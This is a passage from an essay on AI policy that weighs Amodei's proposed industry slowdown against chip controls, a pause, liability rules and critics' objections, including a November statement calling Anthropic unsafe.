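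So Amodei's year or two is achievable without an agreement with China, but only if the controls work well. This assumes that both countries progress steadily, which they would not do in an intelligence explosion. No plausible controls would provide the many years Lifland wants, so on his view an agreement is essential. Controls may also make an agreement harder to reach, as Lee's question suggests, although they give the United States something to offer in return.

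Lifland's pause would also test the premise that China will race regardless, which neither Amodei nor his Chinese critics can settle by argument. If China slowed down too, the premise would be false. If it raced ahead, the United States would have lost some of its lead but gained evidence for the premise. The test is far from perfect, because China could negotiate in bad faith while catching up, and American companies might refuse to restart slowly once allowed to resume. A short pause with outside monitoring would limit the first risk.

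Others think any slowdown is a mistake. Leavy calls Amodei's plan a gift to China. He argues that a country can win either by building the open models everyone else depends on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatens both routes. He has a point about open models. Inspectors might block a model's release because nobody can recall it once the public has downloaded it. But a country would not easily dominate others through a popular open model, because they can keep and modify their copies without the developer's permission.

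The Chinese response also fits badly with the idea of a gift to China. President Trump claimed that only China was pleased by what he called a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres, yet Chinese state media attacked Amodei's essay within a day. They objected mainly to the chip controls, so Beijing might still welcome an American slowdown without them. Leavy's argument is therefore stronger against Lifland's unconditional pause than against Amodei's plan, which also tries to slow China.

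David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that companies were free to slow down but should get nothing in return, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wanted liability for harm to discipline them instead of a system of government approval. His argument challenges companies that say racing is too dangerous, since they don't need permission to stop. But a company that stops alone gets little safety if its competitors continue, and a common rule would solve that problem. Amodei wants liability in addition to regulation, and he is surely right that liability alone isn't enough, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

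Karpf distrusts Amodei as the person proposing the rules. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A speed limit for all companies would tend to preserve the leader's position, which is a good reason for somebody else to set and enforce it. The limit could still be a good idea, and in most race models a leader that slows down does more good than a follower that does.

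On 18 November, the day before the share sale, a wider group of critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, as The Next Web reported. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the pledge the company had dropped in February. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark were among the signers, who numbered more than 1,000 within a week. The charge of inconsistency is serious, but it applies to anyone who acts on the preemption argument. The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to go faster, so we can't infer from their shared criticism what they want Anthropic to do instead.

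Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. As with OpenAI's 2018 promise, the company itself would judge whether the condition had been met. Anthropic could make the promise much more credible by saying now what evidence would make it stop, and by letting the evaluators in its offices report publicly whether that evidence has appeared.
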